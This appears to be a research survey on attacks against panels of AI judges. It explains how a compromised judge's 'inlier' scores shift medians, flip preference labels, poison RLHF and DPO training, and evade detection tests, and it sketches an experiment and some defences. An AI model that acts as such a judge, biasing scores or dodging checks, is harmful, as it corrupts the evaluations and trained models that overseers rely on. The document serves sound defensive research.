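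Each judge's score also pulls the combined score towards itself. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of language models that assess the risk of doing business with merchants, calculates that this makes a judge's deviation look 20% smaller on a panel of five. With three judges and a plain mean, the deviation looks a third smaller, and a judge would have to be more than 7.5 points from the average of the other two before it lost any trust.

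The problem can be worse with a median. If the compromised evaluator's score becomes the median, its distance from the combined score is zero, so that evaluator gains the maximum trust while the honest evaluators gain less. The attacker also receives the highest payment for agreement, because evaluators earn more for being close to the combined score.

Tian and colleagues suggest recalibrating the update and occasionally including tasks with stronger supervision. Recalibration alone would not stop an inlier attack. If the break-even distance were one point instead of five, an attacker who stayed within one point would still gain trust, while the honest evaluator, whose distance averages 2.1 points, would tend to lose it.

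The group's later papers leave the question open. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the same four rules under several attacks, but shows the results in graphs and does not state how large the false scores were. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains judge models that need no reference answer, and focuses on accuracy and cost.

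### One compromised judge among nine

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) had large language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judge ten answers to an exam question. They scored each answer on five criteria, for a total of up to 100 points. The system combined the scores with a geometric median and chose the highest-scoring answer. One of the nine judges was compromised and gave 100 to an answer from a malicious model and 0 to every other answer. The honest judges gave the malicious answer at most 39, so the compromised judge's scores were not inliers. The system still chose a correct answer.

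Jo published every judge's total for every answer, so readers can work out what a subtler attacker could have done. Suppose the compromised judge wants answer 8, which is wrong, to win. The table shows the four leading answers, with the ordinary median of the judges' totals as the combined score.

| Answer | Honest totals, sorted | Median if the ninth judge reports 0 | Inlier report | Median with the inlier report |
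|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 66, 82, 83, 84, 96, 99, 100, 100 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 6 (correct) | 66, 79, 82, 84, 89, 92, 99, 100 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 1 (correct) | 52, 53, 80, 83, 95, 98, 100, 100 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 8 (wrong) | 49, 66, 66, 82, 85, 95, 100, 100 | 82 | 85 | 85 |

The wrong answer, answer 8, wins by a point. Each of the four reports matches an honest judge's total, and a judge that gave four good-looking answers 84, 84, 83 and 85 would not look suspicious. With the same reports, answer 7 would have stayed ahead of answer 8 by 88.2 to 80.9 under the mean and by 89.7 to 82.7 under a trimmed mean with k = 1. No inlier report could have put answer 8 ahead under either rule.

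Jo's system applies the geometric median to the five criteria, but the table lists only totals, so the system's outcome could differ from one based on the totals. Jo warns that wide disagreement among honest judges makes the geometric median vulnerable. Jo did not see this happen, because the honest judges heavily marked down the malicious answers, which contained advertisements and altered numbers.

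In another test, Jo kept the eight honest judges and added compromised ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six compromised judges, but with seven it chose the malicious answer. By Jo's formula, (n − 1)/2, the geometric median should tolerate seven compromised judges out of 15, although Jo describes seven as beyond its tolerance. The failure looks like a large bias below the breakdown point, which is possible because the honest judges disagree and partly cancel each other out. The ordinary median of the totals would still have put answer 7 ahead of the malicious answer, by 66 to 39.

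### The missing experiment

No published test appears to cover compromised AI judges that consistently push scores in one direction while staying inside the honest range. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) studies a related but different attack, in which a model outside the panel writes a confident, false statement and the attacker presents it to a judge as another panel member's opinion. This changes what an honest judge reports, whereas an inlier attack leaves the honest scores unchanged. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa analysed 99,715 scores from their medical panel, but all came from judges working normally.

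The scores that Acharya and colleagues released would be enough for a direct test, with no need to run any models. It could work as follows:

1. **Form the panels.** Take the 13 judges' scores on HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback. Form all 1,287 possible panels of five and all 1,716 possible panels of seven, because three-judge panels cannot distinguish the trimmed mean from the median.
2. **Choose the compromised judges.** Replace one judge in each panel of five and two in each panel of seven, and keep the same judges compromised on every answer. Try every choice of judges, strict and lenient.
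3. **Choose the direction.** Mark half the answers at random as the attacker's favourites. Raise their scores and lower the rest.
4. **Set the false scores.** On each quality, copy the honest score that moves the median as far as possible. In a panel of five, this is the third-lowest of the four honest scores for a favourite and the second-lowest for any other answer. In a second version, copy the highest or lowest honest score.
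5. **Limit what the attacker knows.** Repeat the test with an attacker who sees only the judges outside the panel and has to guess the honest scores from theirs.

The experiment should compare the mean, the median, the geometric median and trimmed means with different values of k. It should mainly measure how much the gap between favourites and other answers grows relative to the same panel with the replaced judges' real scores. A control in which the compromised judges copy a randomly chosen honest judge would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of losing a judge. The experiment should also count how many answers cross a pass mark and how many pairs change order.

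The original experiments measured root-mean-square error, which would largely hide the attack. If a panel's error is already 1 point, a 0.3-point shift unrelated to that error raises it only to 1.04.

For a panel of five with one compromised judge and k = 1, independent normal scores would give the following average shifts for a favourite, measured from the honest centre:

| The compromised judge copies | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
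|---|---|---|---|
| The third-lowest of four honest scores | 0.06σ | 0.10σ | 0.30σ |
| The highest honest score | 0.21σ | 0.34σ | 0.30σ |

Real scores often come in whole points and real judges share mistakes, so the measured shifts could be quite different. The experiment would also assume that the attacker can make a judge return any chosen score. Testing that assumption would require running judges that have a backdoor, or hiding instructions in the answers they score.

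## How far AI judges disagree, and when a shift changes a label

Every limit on an inlier attack so far is a multiple of σ, the spread of the honest judges' scores, so the damage an attacker can do in practice depends on how much real judges differ when they score the same output. The attack has not been tested on AI judges, but several studies have measured how much they disagree.

### Disagreement in score points

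Few papers report σ directly, but some report the average distance between two judges' scores, which is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, if the scores are independent and normal. On their medical panel, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa found average distances from 0.058 (Ministral and OLMo) to 0.125 (Nemotron and Qwen) on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies a σ between about 0.05 and 0.11. One compromised judge of five could then move the median by 0.015 to 0.033 on average, which is very small compared with the panel's threshold of 0.4.

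However, these distances cover all seven kinds of harm, including some that almost never apply. The average score for privacy harm was 0.011, so the judges mostly agreed on zero. On the typhoid answer discussed earlier, their scores for false or incomplete information ran from 0.30 to 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even with that spread, the formulas predict an average shift of only 0.13 for two compromised judges, but the attack on that answer moved its median by 0.30. The formulas give averages, but the shift on any one output depends on where the gaps between the honest scores fall.

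Judges can agree on a ranking and still disagree about individual outputs. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether groups of AI agents keep accurate shared records. GPT-4o, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B each checked the records against lists of facts. All three ranked the tested set-ups in the same order, but their scores for a single record differed by 0.126 to 0.139 on average.

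The legal benchmark described at the start gives a third estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the median differed by 0.035 to 0.066 on average, depending on the measure. For three independent, normally distributed scores, the average difference is 0.26σ. The table converts all three sets of measurements, assuming that scores are normally distributed and combined by taking the median.

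| Judges | Estimated σ, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Average shift by one compromised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Five, scoring medical harm | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.015 to 0.033 |
| Three, checking facts | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Three, scoring legal work | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.075 to 0.14 |

Even without an attacker, replacing the median with the mean would move at least a quarter of the legal scores on each measure by more than 0.05.

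Four of the models that the full panel of three judges scored (Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) lie between 0.415 and 0.435 on the leaderboard's main score for legal reasoning. That score averages two measures, for which the estimated shifts are 0.075 and 0.14. A compromised judge that always favoured one of the four could therefore add roughly 0.11 to that model's score, about five times the gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores. The estimate is rough because each score is a rate over a limited number of yes-or-no decisions, and the normal curve fits such rates only loosely.

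### Agreement coefficients and correlations

Other studies report a coefficient that must be converted into a spread. In *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), nine judges scored 120 items three times each, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.042. For numerical scores, alpha compares the squared differences between judges on the same item with the squared differences between any two scores in the data. It is 1 if the judges agree perfectly and 0 if two scores for the same item are no closer than two scores picked at random. At 0.042, σ is about 98% of the standard deviation of all the scores.

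Each judge was consistent enough with itself that a classifier could identify it from the scores alone 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite Nasser's result as a strong reason to use a median. It is a good reason to distrust any single judge, but disagreement between judges also helps an attacker, who can shift a score further while keeping it within the range of honest scores.

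*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* reports average judge biases from −0.33 to +0.77, a span of more than one point. An attacker who copies the most generous judge could therefore inflate scores considerably while staying within the range of the honest judges.

Acharya and colleagues report an average correlation between two judges' scores of 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. If every judge's scores have the same standard deviation, σ is √(1 − ρ) times that standard deviation, where ρ is the correlation. σ is then 71% of one judge's standard deviation at a correlation of 0.49 and 54% at 0.71.

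These percentages are too low if some judges are consistently stricter, because constant differences between judges don't affect correlation. On the medical panel, Ministral and Gemma were the most correlated pair, at 0.53, yet Ministral was the most lenient judge, with an average harm score of 0.07, and Gemma was the strictest, with an average of 0.16.

### When honest judges share their mistakes

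Judges that make the same mistakes give similar scores, which narrows the honest range and limits the attacker, but those scores may cluster around a wrong value. Suppose the right score for an answer is 6.0 and the honest judges are centred on 7.0 with σ = 0.3. One compromised judge of five can move the median by about 0.1, while the honest judges' shared error is 1.0. The maximum bias does not include that error because it is measured from the honest centre.

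Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured AI judges' shared errors on pairs of answers where the better one is known. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

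The table uses these figures to estimate what happens if an attacker takes over one of three such judges, assuming each honest judge is right 92% of the time.

| The two honest judges | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Split, so the compromised judge decides | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |

Correlation between the judges' errors more than halves the share of pairs that the attacker can decide, but it multiplies the share that the panel gets wrong whatever the attacker does. An attacker who wanted a wrong verdict on every pair would succeed on about 11% of them, compared with 15% if the errors were independent. With all three judges honest, the panel was wrong on 6.7% of pairs, compared with 1.8% if the errors were independent.

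Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it less accurate. The six frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges on RewardBench. Adding five small open-weight models, each right only about two thirds of the time, doubled that to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone did slightly better, at 93.3%.

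Unanimous agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges can share the same errors. Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. About half of the shared errors were false findings of contradiction. An attacker who wants an error the judges already tend to make may not need to compromise any of them.

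Counting correlated votes as separate evidence also makes a small shift look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one set of answers. For one type of question, 28% of samples showed a significant difference when each vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once.

### When a shift changes a result

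Whether a shift changes a pass/fail label depends on the margin, the distance between the combined score and the pass mark. Suppose σ is 1 point, the pass mark is 6, and an attacker controls one judge of five. The average shift of 0.30 points lifts answers that would have scored between 5.7 and 6.0 over the mark. If combined scores are normally distributed with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 7% of answers fall in that band.

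For a single answer, the margin is easier to count in judges than in points, because comparing the median with a mark amounts to a majority vote on whether the answer reaches that mark. One compromised judge of five can change the label only if two of the four honest judges score the answer above the mark and two score it below, however close to the mark their scores are.

An attacker can shift the gap between two outputs' scores twice as far as a single score, by raising one and lowering the other. One compromised judge of five moves the gap by about 0.59σ. If, for example, honest gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ, about 22% of pairs change winner in the attacker's favour, and the output the attacker prefers wins 72% of the time instead of 50%.

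Whether that illustration is realistic depends on how much outputs differ in quality compared with how much judges differ in opinion. The correlation between judges gives a rough estimate of this ratio. If a share ρ of the variance in scores comes from the outputs and the rest from disagreement between judges, the gap between two random outputs has a standard deviation of σ · √(2ρ/(1 − ρ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the disagreement.

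| Correlation between judges | Standard deviation of honest gaps | Pairs that change winner, one compromised judge of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (Nasser's nine judges) | 0.3σ | 48% |
| 0.33 (matches the illustration) | 1.0σ | 22% |
| 0.49 (HelpSteer 2) | 1.4σ | 17% |
| 0.71 (UltraFeedback) | 2.2σ | 11% |

The first row treats Krippendorff's alpha as a correlation. With so little agreement, the honest judges' ranking of a pair was already close to random, and the attacker can choose which item ranks higher. The calculation applies the average shift to every pair and counts the judges' shared errors as real differences in quality.

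It also pairs outputs at random, whereas preference data usually pairs two answers to the same prompt, often from the same model. If such answers are closer in quality than randomly paired ones, the gaps between their honest scores are smaller and more pairs flip.

### Coarse scales

Judges rarely use the whole scale. On the medical panel, OLMo gave 0, 0.2 or 0.5 in 98.5% of cases, and Qwen used only seven different values, while Nemotron used 28. When scores come in steps, an average shift of 0.03 may mean the median moves by 0.3 on one answer in ten and doesn't change on the other nine.

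Suppose an attacker controls only Ministral and wants the panel's scores to make the answer about eye charts look more harmful. The attacker can't move the medians for social harm and privacy harm, because every honest judge gave 0. The attacker can't raise the median for damage to trust in medical knowledge either, because that median and the next honest score up are both 0.20. The other four medians can rise by 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15 without any score leaving the honest range.

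Together, these changes raise the answer's weighted total from 0.08 to about 0.14. The label stays the same because the highest median, now 0.25, is still below the threshold of 0.4. So an attack that changes no labels could still distort a comparison of average totals.

OLMo normally uses three values, and only 0.5 is above the 0.4 threshold. The smallest change that crosses the threshold and still looks typical of OLMo is therefore from 0.2 to 0.5. The parser can also produce a score exactly at the threshold. If a judge's first two replies are unreadable, the system asks for LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH and converts HIGH to 0.4. Three of these HIGH replies are enough to label an answer Critical, although the judges' instructions describe scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "Acceptable".

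When judges make yes-or-no decisions, how far an attacker can shift the result depends on whether the panel combines those decisions before or after totaling them. Suppose two honest judges check a legal memo against ten requirements. One finds that it meets five and the other six, with four in common. If the panel takes the median of the judges' totals, as Zhang and colleagues do, a compromised third judge can set the result from 0.5 to 0.6. If the panel instead voted on each requirement, that judge would decide all three on which the honest judges disagree, and could set the result from 0.4 to 0.7.

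### From flipped labels to trained models

Many training methods turn a pair of scores into a preference label and discard the margin. Flipping a pair produces the same kind of label whether the honest judges separated the two scores by 0.1 points or by 3. An inlier attack can flip mainly the close pairs, and a person checking those labels would find them easy to accept.

A compromised judge is like a dishonest annotator who can change labels but not prompts or answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls changing only the labels arguably the most realistic way to poison preference data. It describes work from 2024, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to flipped labels and that existing defences offer limited protection.

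*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains how flipped labels add up in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability p of being the better answer, the label pushes the model towards that answer with strength 1 − p. If an attacker flips the label, it pushes the model towards the other answer with strength p. The flip therefore changes the push by (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever the model has learned so far.

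Each flipped label therefore contributes a fixed push, whose direction depends on how the two answers differ. This is exact for log-linear models, which choose between answers using a weighted sum of the answers' features. For neural networks in general, the push changes as the model learns, so adding up the pushes is only an approximation.

A consistent shift is dangerous because its effects add up. Suppose an attacker flips 1,000 labels, always in favour of the longer answer, and the length difference is similar in every pair. If each flip pushes towards length by one unit, the total push is 1,000 units. If the flips had nothing to do with length, they would mostly cancel and leave about 32 units, the square root of 1,000. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) likewise distinguishes random labelling errors from targeted flips that steer a model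 towards an outcome the attacker chose.

No single percentage of altered labels marks the point at which a model starts to change. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the answer pairs about one topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The reward model, which learns from the labels how to score answers, then learns the wrong preferences for that topic. The effect depends on the share of labels flipped within the topic, which can be high even when the share in the whole dataset is low.

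In the earlier illustration, 1,000 of 10,000 pairs contain one answer that recommends the attacker's product and one that doesn't. If quality is unrelated to the recommendation, one compromised judge out of five flips about 220 labels, or 2.2% of the dataset. But the answer with the recommendation then wins 72% of those 1,000 pairs. A reward model that fits these labels would learn odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of recommending the product, instead of the even odds it would have learned from honest labels.

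The preference doesn't have to be visible in the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a biased judge passed behavioural traits to a neutral model through preference labels alone, each carrying one bit. The main experiments assumed access to the judge's probabilities for each possible reply, and only preliminary tests used verdicts that the judge wrote out.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect for scores. Judge models given a favourite animal scored material that didn't mention animals. Judges of syllable strings gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers differed in how highly they scored large ones. Changing a letter in the strings moved the judges' scores and the trained model in the same direction.

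The paper distinguishes between a judge having a preference and that preference affecting the trained model. The preference affects the model only if it creates score differences among the candidate answers that training compares. An attacker who adds 0.3 points only to answers with a certain feature can therefore teach the model to produce that feature, as long as some candidates have it and others don't.

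A median blocks many of these small differences, because a small change in one judge's score moves the median only when that score is the middle one, with no ties. On the medical panel, Ministral's score equalled the median in 70.6% of cases and Gemma's in 53.2%. Many of these were ties, often at zero, so a small change by either judge would have moved the median in fewer cases.

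## Detecting and limiting small consistent shifts

A single score that is 0.3σ too high looks like any other score, but the shift is easier to find when a judge makes it on every output. Honest errors are high about as often as they are low, so they mostly cancel in an average, while a consistent shift does not. Worker momentum, a defence that averages each worker's updates in distributed training, also relies on this cancellation.

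### Comparing one judge with the rest

For each output, the operator subtracts the mean of the other judges' scores from the score of the judge under test, then averages these differences over N outputs. With five judges and independent errors, one difference has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/4), or about 1.1σ. The number of outputs needed to detect an average shift of δ is

N = (2.8 · s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms about an honest judge to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of catching a shift of size δ. For a shift of 0.3σ and s = 1.1σ, N is about 105. An operator who tests all five judges regularly may prefer a false-alarm rate of 1%, which takes about 157 outputs.

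A shift of 0.3σ is also roughly the minimum that one compromised judge of five needs for its full effect on the median. The judge must always report at least the third-lowest of the four honest scores, which is on average 0.30σ above the centre. An attacker who copies exactly that score is easier to catch than the formula suggests, because the differences between its scores and the other judges' mean have a standard deviation of only about 0.33σ, far less than an honest judge's. Adding noise would hide this low variation, but downward noise would reduce the attacker's influence and upward noise would increase the average difference.

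The harder problem is that honest judges also fail the test, since some are always stricter than others. The operator can instead look for a change in a judge's average, which takes about 210 outputs before the change and 210 after it, or subtract each judge's long-run average from its scores. Subtracting the average removes a constant shift, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether it came from an attacker or from the judge's ordinary strictness.

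### Shifts on chosen outputs

Subtracting a judge's average does little against an attacker who shifts only some outputs. If a judge adds 0.3σ to 1% of its scores, its average rises by 0.003σ, so subtracting the average leaves a shift of 0.297σ on those outputs. Averages are also nearly useless for detecting the attack, because the number of scores needed grows with the square of the factor by which averaging dilutes the shift.

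| Share of outputs shifted by 0.3σ | Average shift over all outputs | Outputs needed when testing them all together | Record needed when testing only the affected kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3σ | 105 | 105 |
| 10% | 0.03σ | about 10,500 | about 1,050 |
| 1% | 0.003σ | about 1 million | about 10,500 |

If an attacker raises the scores of half the outputs and lowers the scores of the other half by the same amount, the average shift is zero, so no sample is large enough to detect the attack from that average.

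The last column assumes that the operator knows which feature to test. If the attacker favours answers that recommend a product, 105 such answers are enough to detect the shift, but only if the operator thinks to test for that product. Testing 1,000 candidate features requires a stricter test, but this raises the number of affected outputs needed only from 105 to about 320. The candidates still have to include the right feature. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, judges favoured strings that shared letters with an animal's name, a feature few operators would have thought to include.

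### Leaving the judge out of the consensus

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, the merchant-risk study, compares each judge with the mean of the others, because including the judge itself would shrink its measured deviation by 20% on a panel of five. The random variation would also shrink by 20%, so the sample sizes above would stay the same, but a fixed alarm level would become less sensitive. An operator who investigates deviations of half a point would miss a judge that is 0.6 points too high, because the measured deviation would be 0.48.

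With a median, the measured deviation can fall to zero. A compromised evaluator could gain trust in the same way under the weights that Tian and colleagues tested.

Leaving out one judge isn't enough when several shift together. If m of n judges shift by δ and the other h are honest, each compromised judge appears to deviate by δ · h/(n − 1), and each honest judge appears to deviate by δ · m/(n − 1) in the opposite direction. With two compromised judges of five, the compromised judges appear 0.75δ too high and the honest ones 0.5δ too low. Detecting one of the compromised judges then takes about 190 outputs.

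The operator can recover the full shift by comparing the average score of the two suspect judges with that of the other three. This takes about 73 outputs for a known pair, or about 125 if the operator tests all ten pairs and corrects for the multiple tests.

Such a test can show that two judges differ from three, but it can't show which group is wrong. Judges can also give similar scores because they are related. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a panel with three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. On news summaries, agreement averaged 0.71 among the three Claude judges and 0.58 among the three small judges from different companies, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Model size also differed between the groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the company. Still, an operator looking for collusion would have to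 allow for patterns like this.

In the merchant-risk study, comparing the AI judges with one another made the wrong one look biased. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points lower than the other AI judges did, suggesting it was harsh, but its scores were only 0.01 points below the average of 26 payment-industry experts. Across all the judges, AI scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts', and no comparison among the judges could have revealed that.

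### Scores checked by people

Human scores give the operator a reference that compromised judges cannot move. The same formula applies, but s now includes the reviewers' own errors. For a shift of 0.3σ on every output:

| Human reference | s | Outputs to check |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.00σ | 87 |
| Mean of three reviewers, each as variable as a judge | 1.15σ | 116 |
| One such reviewer | 1.41σ | 174 |

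These measures are practical against a constant shift, but detecting a shift on only 1% of outputs by random checking would take nearly 900,000 human scores, even if the reviewers made no errors.

Real checks are much smaller. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the authors reviewed 664 of a judge's verdicts from training and agreed with 89.3%. By the formula, a check of that size could detect a judge that passes at least about 3.5 percentage points more items than people do. The actual threshold is somewhat higher because the verdicts came from only 100 responses and are not independent. If an attacker had altered 1% of the verdicts, the sample would have contained about seven altered ones.

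If one of five judges is compromised, reviewers can see every pass/fail label it changed by checking only the three-to-two votes, because it can change a label only when the four honest judges are evenly split. With two compromised judges of seven, a changed label can end in a four-to-three or a five-to-two vote, so reviewers would have to check both kinds. If each of five judges independently passes 90% of outputs, about 8% of outputs split three to two. The share is much higher where many outputs are borderline. Checking close votes doesn't help with shifts in average scores that change no label.

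### Narrowing the honest spread

An operator can also limit the attack by reducing σ. The permitted shift is proportional to σ, so halving σ halves the damage in score points. Halving σ also makes any fixed shift easier to detect, so a shift that took 105 outputs to find would take about 26.

**Clearer rubrics** have the best direct evidence, though the effect is small. Han and Kim used Claude Opus 5.5 to split each rubric into clauses and rewrite the ones on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, which corresponds to a σ about 8% or 9% smaller if the overall spread of scores stays the same. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely changed alpha. The gain on chatbot dialogue fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance, and medical conversations showed no gain.

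Agreement with human ratings did not detectably improve on any of the three datasets. It was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the others, although the differences could be chance. When a clause has two reasonable readings, the editor has no information about which one the human raters had in mind. It may choose the wrong one, and the judges who had read the clause correctly then no longer dissent.

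The method would also give a compromised judge influence over the rubric. If four honest judges agree on a clause and the compromised fifth dissents, the clause's disagreement rate rises from zero to 40%, because the fifth judge is in four of the ten pairs. The editor then reads that judge's written reasons before rewriting the clause.

Sharing a basic rubric increases agreement between judges more than refining it does. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by two models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation between judges averaged 0.22 for one model's writing and 0.25 for the other's. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as style and structure, raised these averages to 0.54 and 0.70. By the earlier conversion, σ fell by about 23% and 37%. When the judges shared a full rubric,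 the correlations changed little further, to 0.61 and 0.65. Most panels already share a rubric, so they have this benefit.

Evidence for breaking a rubric into small items is mixed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work in which fine-grained items gave more reproducible results across judges, but finds that a verdict on one item shifts with the other items in the same prompt. Asking about each item separately avoids this but requires one call per item. In Han and Kim's test, presenting the rubric as a list of clauses lowered alpha slightly on two of the three datasets.

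Judges' scores can also be close together because the judges overlooked the same problem, which makes a bad median score harder to manipulate. One of Song and colleagues' tasks was a pitch for a tutoring company in China, and the answer projected fast growth in a business that the government had banned in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. When the researchers made the judges recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Gemini stayed at 9.9, Claude dropped to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. An attacker controlling Claude could then have set the median anywhere from 3.7 to 9.9.

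**Common score anchors** are example answers with agreed scores, which an operator can use to put all the judges on one scale. How much this could reduce the spread σ depends on how much of it comes from constant differences in strictness. Song and colleagues report an average correlation between judges of 0.72, and 0.67 on a measure that also penalises constant differences. If the judges' scores vary equally, removing those differences would reduce σ by roughly a tenth. For DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring of the 32 models tested, the two figures were 0.62 and 0.38, and σ would fall by well over a third.

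Adjusting a judge's scores with too few anchors can make them worse, because errors in the estimated adjustment affect every later score. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), fitting a judge's scale to human-scored items lowered its correlation with human scores when there were fewer than about 40 to 80 anchors. For one judge, based on Gemma 3, the adjusted scores never beat the original ones. The experiment measured agreement with people, not the spread between judges.

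**Repeated scoring** averages out the variation between runs of the same judge, but not the differences between judges. In Han and Kim's repeat runs on news summaries, GPT-6 Luna changed its score in 25% of pairs of runs, while the other four judges did so in 2% to 10%. If a fifth of σ² comes from variation between runs, averaging ten runs of every judge reduces σ by about 9% and costs ten times as much.

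Adding independent judges doesn't reduce σ, but it does reduce the median's average shift if the attacker still controls only one judge. For example, the shift falls from 0.56σ with three judges to 0.20σ with seven.

Acharya and colleagues recommend about three judges for panels like theirs, because the judges' errors are so correlated that a fourth hardly improves accuracy. That reasoning doesn't apply to attacks, because an error that all the honest judges share shifts their scores equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

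Adding judges can be inexpensive. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 calls at batch rates, or roughly a fifth of a cent per call. At that rate, four more judges would cost less than a cent per output. Their panel was mostly small or medium models giving very short replies, so larger models or long outputs would cost more.

### Looking at several scores together

When judges score several qualities, a rule can consider each judge's scores as a set. Acharya and colleagues give the example of a judge that returns 0 and 5 when the right scores are both 2.5. Each score is off by 2.5 points, but the straight-line distance from the right point is 3.54 because it combines both errors. The geometric median also limits the judge to one pull of fixed strength across both qualities, whereas separate medians would give it a full vote on each.

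This does not stop a compromised judge whose scores stay close to those of the honest judges. Suppose three honest judges give (2.0, 2.0), (3.0, 2.2) and (2.5, 3.3), which average to the right scores, (2.5, 2.5).

| Fourth judge | Its distance from the right scores | Geometric median of all four | Movement caused by the fourth judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (2.57, 2.40) | – |
| (0, 5) | 3.54 | (2.32, 2.83) | 0.50 |
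| (2.5, 3.0) | 0.50 | (2.50, 3.00) | 0.60 |

The compromised judge's moderate scores move the result further than the extreme ones, even though they are closer to the right scores than any honest judge's. This weakness is general with four judges and two qualities, because the geometric median is the compromised judge's point whenever that point lies inside the triangle formed by the three honest points. The rule takes almost no compute and loses little accuracy when there is no attack.

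Covariance-based filtering relies on scores for different qualities usually rising and falling together. Suppose honest judges' deviations on helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.9. A judge that is 1σ high on both is the same straight-line distance from the centre as one that is 1σ high on helpfulness and 1σ low on correctness. Adjusting for the correlation makes the distances 1.0 and 4.5 respectively, so a filter would remove only the second judge, whose combination of scores is unusual.

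An attacker can avoid the filter by raising both scores in the usual proportion. Moving a fifth of a panel by 0.3σ raises the variance of the scores by only 1.4%, and five judges are far too few to measure such a change on one output. The filter may also remove an honest judge that correctly rates an answer as helpful in tone but wrong, a judgment the operator would want to keep.

Covariances between judges' errors become more useful over many outputs. If two compromised judges raise their scores by 0.3σ on half the outputs and lower them by the same amount on the rest, their average scores don't change, but their errors develop a correlation of about 0.08. An operator with a reliable reference could detect that correlation in about 1,150 outputs if the judges' errors were otherwise independent. If the judges shift their scores on only 1% of outputs, detection would take nearly 10 million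 outputs.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use covariances to separate quality from influences that affect several judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. Their method works in three steps:

1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores over many outputs, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the others are taken into account.
2. Split that matrix into a part with few entries, for direct links between particular judges, and a part built from a few patterns shared by many judges.
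3. Treat the strongest shared pattern as quality, and weight the judges by how closely they follow it.

A second version handles yes-or-no judgments and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups that are independent apart from the shared influences, and uses the relations among all three groups to distinguish quality from the other influences.

With 11 to 20 small judges, the covariance version had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, on average 17% lower than the plain mean's. It was less accurate than the plain mean on three of the five preference datasets. On one of those three, the covariance version was 54% accurate, compared with 63% for the plain mean and 70% for the three-group version.

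Zhao and colleagues also tested answers containing phrases that trick judges into marking them correct. With the phrase "Thought process:", majority voting accepted 67% of the wrong answers and the three-group version accepted none, but the three-group version still accepted more than 40% with some other tricks. These tricks act on honest judges through the answer, and the main experiments include no compromised judges.

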